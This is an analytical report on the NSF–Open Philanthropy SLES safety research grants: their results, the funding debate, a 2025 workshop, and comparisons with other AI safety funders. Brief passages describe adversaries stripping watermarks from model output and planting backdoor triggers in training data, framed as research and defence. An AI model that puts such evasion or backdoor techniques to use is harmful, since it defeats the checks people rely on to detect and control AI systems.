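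The theorem does not rule out weaker watermarks. A watermark may survive if the adversary can change the output only slightly, and it can still be used to catch people who don't try to hide anything. The basic proof also assumes that the adversary has a perfect way to judge quality, whereas real methods make mistakes.

Hanlin Zhang presented the theorem in the investigators' session of the 2025 workshop. The paper appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the first awards being announced, so the grant could have funded little of the original work.

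### How strong are the guarantees?

A worst-case guarantee holds for every case within stated limits, while a probabilistic one allows some failures and gives a bound or a calculated value for how often they occur. Empirical evidence applies only to the cases tested and others similar enough to them.

| Result | Kind of evidence | Main assumption | Largest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujinami and colleagues | Probabilistic bound on average cost | Linear system and enough data | Three simulated state variables |
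| Tran and colleagues, failure probabilities | Calculated probability | Known distribution of inputs | Aircraft networks of about 300 neurons; a simulated cruise control |
| Tran and colleagues, image classifier | Worst-case proof | Tiny changes to chosen pixels | VGG16, for one image |
| *Watermarks in the Sand* | Worst-case proof of a limit | Checkable quality and many connected answers | Any model that meets the assumptions |
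| Kulkarni and colleagues | Empirical crash rates | Tests resemble real use | Two simulated cars |

Each positive guarantee either covers a small system or proves a narrow claim. VGG16 is by far the largest network with such a guarantee, but the proof covers only the least realistic disturbance. VGG16 is also old, and today's leading language models are thousands of times larger. The watermarking theorem applies to large models, but it is an impossibility result.

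Worst-case guarantees may be possible without verifying the large network at all. The Illinois and South Carolina team wants to let a learned controller drive until a monitor hands control to a simpler one with much stronger assurances, a design known as Simplex. If the handover always comes while the simpler controller can still recover, the system stays safe whatever the learned controller does. The proof then depends on the timing of the handover and on the simpler controller's model of the vehicle. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) describes an earlier version, in which the simpler controller manages a car's speed and keeps its wheels from slipping. Taylor Tucker reported for the University of Illinois that the new project builds on the same control method and that the team hoped to experiment with electric cars and quadrotors by the project's third year.

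None of the four papers in the table reports a test on a physical machine, though the teams had planned such tests. Matni and George Pappas intended to use a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. According to Xiang, the ProbStar team intended to use F1Tenth cars, a small-scale platform for autonomous driving. Xiang's part of the grant was due to end on November 30, 2026.

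## What did joint public and philanthropic funding achieve?

Open Philanthropy could have given its $5 million directly to university researchers. Supporters of going through NSF hoped that a federal program would add public money to private money, give safety research more standing in universities, and reach academics who would never have applied to a private safety fund. These arguments had little to do with any particular result.

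### The case for involving NSF

On January 20, Murphy (2022), in *Action*, asked readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, to help persuade NSF to fund AI safety. The post came more than a year before SLES opened and concerned a different program, the Convergence Accelerator, for which NSF was collecting 2023 topic ideas until February 28. There is no evidence that the campaign led to SLES, although the talks that did lead to it began at about the same time.

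Murphy quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an NSF-funded researcher, about an earlier request of the same kind. A large group of grantees had coordinated their answers, and Dori-Hacohen credited them with getting disinformation chosen as one of two topics for 2021, which brought $9 million in federal grants. She expected the indirect effects to matter more than the research itself. Academics who came for the money would learn about the subject and might keep working on it, and the program managers who read the suggestions might be more receptive to later proposals even if the campaign failed.

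Small indirect effects could be worth a lot at an agency of this size. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence*. A lasting shift of 1 percent of that toward safety would be worth $7 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant. No figures show such a shift.

### The objections

A commenter called Larks replied within hours that the field did not lack money, because at least four groups of effective altruist funders were already looking for safety research to support and all were struggling to spend their money well. Larks thought NSF was unlikely to spend even 2 percent of its annual budget of about $8.5 billion, or $170 million, on safety in 2023. Even if there were $170 million worth of good proposals, private donors could probably fund them all.

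Larks also argued that good safety researchers might well prefer private grants, which were quicker and easier to get. That would leave NSF's money to "existing academics in related fields" who could relabel their work as safety research, and reviewers with impressive credentials but little grasp of the problem might not notice. Larks accepted that NSF could raise the field's prestige, but first wanted to be confident that the agency understood the idea it was promoting.

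Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion site for the AI safety community, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. He had talked to several people at effective altruist and AI alignment organizations that had taken government money, and his impression was that all of them regretted it because it had distorted their research. He also believed that funders like NSF had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology. With less confidence, he worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could encourage a race to build it. Habryka called all this a very rough outline, and he did not name the organizations or explain how funders had derailed nanotechnology.

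Murphy thought wasting some money was acceptable if it produced more good research, and that the surplus of private funding might not last. NSF's request also linked to a 2019 federal research plan that discussed misspecified goals and long-term value alignment, so the agency had some earlier work to build on. To limit the dilution that Larks feared, Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only a narrow, concrete subject, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

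When SLES opened in 2023, safety researchers also asked whether the program would mainly pay for work that makes AI more capable. Some of its supporters thought the rule against safety as a by-product of better performance prevented this. Critics thought the rule excluded only projects whose sole claim to safety was that the model made fewer mistakes. A project that studied safety directly could still qualify, even if it also gave developers a better understanding of how to build powerful models.

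The critics' reading fits the text better. NSF asked how a project would improve safety, but not what else its findings could be used for. For example, Nikolai Matni's theorem on training controllers across many simulated machines concerns keeping a machine stable, which is clearly a safety question, but a method that needs fewer experiments also makes capable robots cheaper to develop. Interpretability raises the same problem, so Murphy's narrower program would not have avoided it.

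### How the forecasts held up

Larks was right about the scale. NSF planned to spend $10 million a year on SLES, about 0.1% of the budget Larks cited. But most of that was federal money that would probably have gone to other computer science research. Private donors would have had to give up something else to fund the same projects themselves, so if the program would not have existed without their $5 million, they got $20 million of research for it.

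It is harder to say whether good proposals were as scarce as Larks thought. The best figures come from the Alignment Project, a fund opened in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The fund received more than 800 applications and made 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Plenty of researchers wanted the money by then, but AISI shortlisted only 101 applications and funded more than half of those, so strong proposals may still have been fairly scarce.

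Larks had expected NSF to take over six months to evaluate proposals. The first round took 158 days from the deadline to the public announcement. The second was probably slower, since at least seven months passed between the deadline and the first known start date, although applicants may have heard earlier.

The forecast about relabeling matters most, and at first it seems to have come true. Alur and colleagues note that most of the investigators came from control theory and similar fields adjacent to AI safety, where Larks expected applicants to come from.

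But NSF had asked for these people. It wanted researchers who could reason rigorously about safety under uncertainty, and its examples of suitable techniques included program analysis, simulation and verification. Alur and colleagues say that autonomous systems for control and robotics prompted the program. A control theorist who proposed to prove that a robot stays stable was answering the call as written. If the program missed what Larks cared about, the agenda that NSF and its partners agreed on is a likelier cause than applicants disguising their work.

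The investigators' backgrounds also fit the hopeful forecast, because supporters wanted to reach academics outside the existing safety community, who would have backgrounds in other subjects. To tell the two forecasts apart, we would need to know whether the grants changed what people worked on. Project titles don't show this, because NSF told every applicant to begin the title with "SLES".

Some of the funded research seems to continue earlier work. Harvard's watermarking theorem was finished within weeks of the award, and the Illinois team is extending a control method it had already published. This is only weak evidence that researchers relabeled existing work, since good grant proposals usually build on earlier research, but it suggests that some of the research would have gone ahead in some form without the program.

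Safety researchers have disagreed about how relevant the first-round projects are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One thought only Sharon Li's project at Wisconsin, on detecting unfamiliar data, was relevant. Another thought most of the projects might be relevant, partly on the mistaken assumption that Open Philanthropy's staff had helped evaluate the proposals. The donors could only observe the evaluation.

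Habryka's forecast of distortion is the hardest to test. There is no public survey of whether the investigators regret taking the money, and about 20 projects could hardly have redirected the whole field. Later private and British funders chose quite different subjects, so there is little sign that NSF's agenda displaced anyone else's. His worry about an arms race concerned prestigious AGI research, and SLES funded little of that kind.

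### The 2025 workshop

NSF had also said it wanted to create a community of researchers. The clearest evidence on that aim is the workshop Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, which about 80 people attended. Because the investigators came from such similar fields, the organizers also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models.

The newcomers were nearly all academics too. The workshop report lists one participant from IBM and one from Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Open Philanthropy. The workshop connected university departments with each other, but not with the companies that build the most capable models.

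Four working groups discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyze it, and defend systems against attack. NSF had excluded the last subject from the program, but the group on definitions also raised it, counting resistance to adversaries as one of three kinds of safety. The other two were keeping a system out of dangerous states and behaving safely toward people.

Alur and colleagues turned these discussions into a research agenda:

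- **Definitions.** A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but in the home of someone who needs assistance it may be a danger. Researchers need languages that can express such differences precisely and can combine absolute rules with statistical ones.
- **Design.** Vision researchers need to test models against rain and fog, not just tiny changes to an image. In medicine, hospitals need a way to retrain a model as new patient data arrive without giving up rigorous evaluation.
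- **Analysis.** Nobody has a good way to combine a probabilistic guarantee for a learned component with a conventional proof about the software around it. Some participants also warned that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.
- **Attacks.** Someone who tampers with a robot's training data could plant a secret signal that later triggers harmful behavior. Interpretability might help defenders find such a weakness, but it could show attackers where to aim.

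The agenda is much closer to current AI than the first-round projects were. It covers language models that use outside tools, AI agents that negotiate with one another, and models that reason at length before answering. But Alur and colleagues did not rank the problems or estimate what solving them would cost, so a funder could cite the agenda to justify almost any safety project.

The workshop report argues for government funding on the grounds that companies neglect safety because it is hard to monetize. This is less convincing for self-driving cars, the subject of many of the grants, than for harms spread thinly over many people. A crash is public and expensive, so the manufacturer has strong reasons to prevent it. Even so, a company gains little from developing a general method that its competitors can copy. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes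 a similar argument, calling basic safety research a global public good, but uses it to justify philanthropic funding. The argument shows that someone other than industry should pay, but not whether that should be a government.

### How other funds did it

Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced 27 safety projects in early 2025. Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that the program was worth $10 million. The table compares the program with SLES and the Alignment Project. For Schmidt Sciences, the entries on who could apply and who chose the projects come from the rules of its 2026 call.

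| | SLES | Alignment Project | Schmidt Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million planned | £27 million | $10 million |
| Projects | Probably 20 | 60 | 27 |
| Average grant | About $1 million (first round) | About £450,000 | About $370,000 |
| Main subject | Systems with learned parts, mostly robots and vehicles | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Language models and AI agents |
| Who could apply | US universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide | Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits worldwide |
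| Who chose | NSF, with outside reviewers | AISI and its partners, with outside reviewers | Its own staff, with outside reviewers |
| Deadline to announcement | 158 days (first round) | 163 days | Unknown |

The Alignment Project was no faster than NSF. UK AISI set an application deadline of September 10, 2025 and promised decisions by November 19, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The public announcement came on February 20, 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Applicants to either program may have heard privately before the public announcements. NSF's reputation for slowness is therefore a weaker argument against it than Larks supposed, at least when the alternative is another government funder.

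The two public funds differ much more in the power they gave their partners. NSF let its donors observe, whereas AISI lets each funder in its coalition use its own criteria to score applications. The guidance does not explain how those scores affect the final choice. The coalition includes Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have a commercial interest in what safety research finds. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which is close to Open Philanthropy's share of SLES. The government announced OpenAI's membership on the same day as the grants, so it is unclear whether the company scored any of the 60 winning applications.

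AISI also gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal before a separate panel judged it. NSF's reviewers, by contrast, only judge finished proposals. AISI's approach is a practical answer to Larks's concern about academics who don't understand the problem, because someone who understands it can steer the project before it is funded.

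The other funds have also supported work that uses methods from the SLES projects. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has supported one project on conformal safety assurance for large language models and another on the formal verification of software. A funder can therefore ask for rigorous methods without ending up with a program mostly about robots.

Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, also affect how much research a donation buys. Schmidt Sciences limits them to 10 percent in its 2026 call, while NSF set no special limit for SLES. If a university adds 50 percent to the direct costs of research, a $1 million grant pays for about $667,000 of research, compared with about $909,000 at 10 percent. Donors who work through NSF give up some of this difference in exchange for the federal money.

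NSF's grants lasted three or four years, longer than most. That comes closer to covering a doctoral student's training than Schmidt Sciences' one to three years. But a plan written in early 2023 may look dated by the time the project ends.

None of the arrangements guaranteed that funding would continue. In February 2026 AISI said that a second round would open that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Schmidt Sciences issued another call, for projects of up to $5 million or more, with a deadline of May 17, 2026. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a further call, worth about $10 million, from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others on the risks of many AI agents interacting.

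NSF has taken a different approach since SLES. *AI Forge* describes a joint program between NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against adversaries. The program includes the subject that SLES left out and the one Murphy had suggested. Its stated purpose is national security. A forum of companies, universities and government bodies is to choose and manage the research, which universities will lead.

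Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge at DARPA, writes in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* that eight leading AI companies helped define the problems, and that projects are worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. AI Forge had 129 participating institutions but no active projects in August 2026, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. There is no evidence that SLES or its workshop led to AI Forge, and the new program has no announced philanthropic partner.

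### The missing evaluation

Neither NSF nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) appears to have published an evaluation of SLES. Open Philanthropy's grant record lists the purpose and amount but no results. The workshop report is a poor substitute for an evaluation because a grantee organized the workshop, and its purpose was to plan new research.

NSF's principles would support evaluating the program as a whole. NSF says in the solicitation that the effects of small projects on society may be best assessed in aggregate, because assessing one project alone is unlikely to be informative.

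The records needed for a good evaluation should already exist. NSF has the proposals it funded and rejected, with their reviews, and it gave the donors access to much of this material. An evaluator could compare what narrowly successful and narrowly unsuccessful applicants published before and after the decision. If the winners moved toward safety and the losers did not, the money probably changed what the winners worked on. If both groups carried on as before, Larks's forecast would look much stronger. With so few awards, the comparison could detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence than the investigators' job titles.
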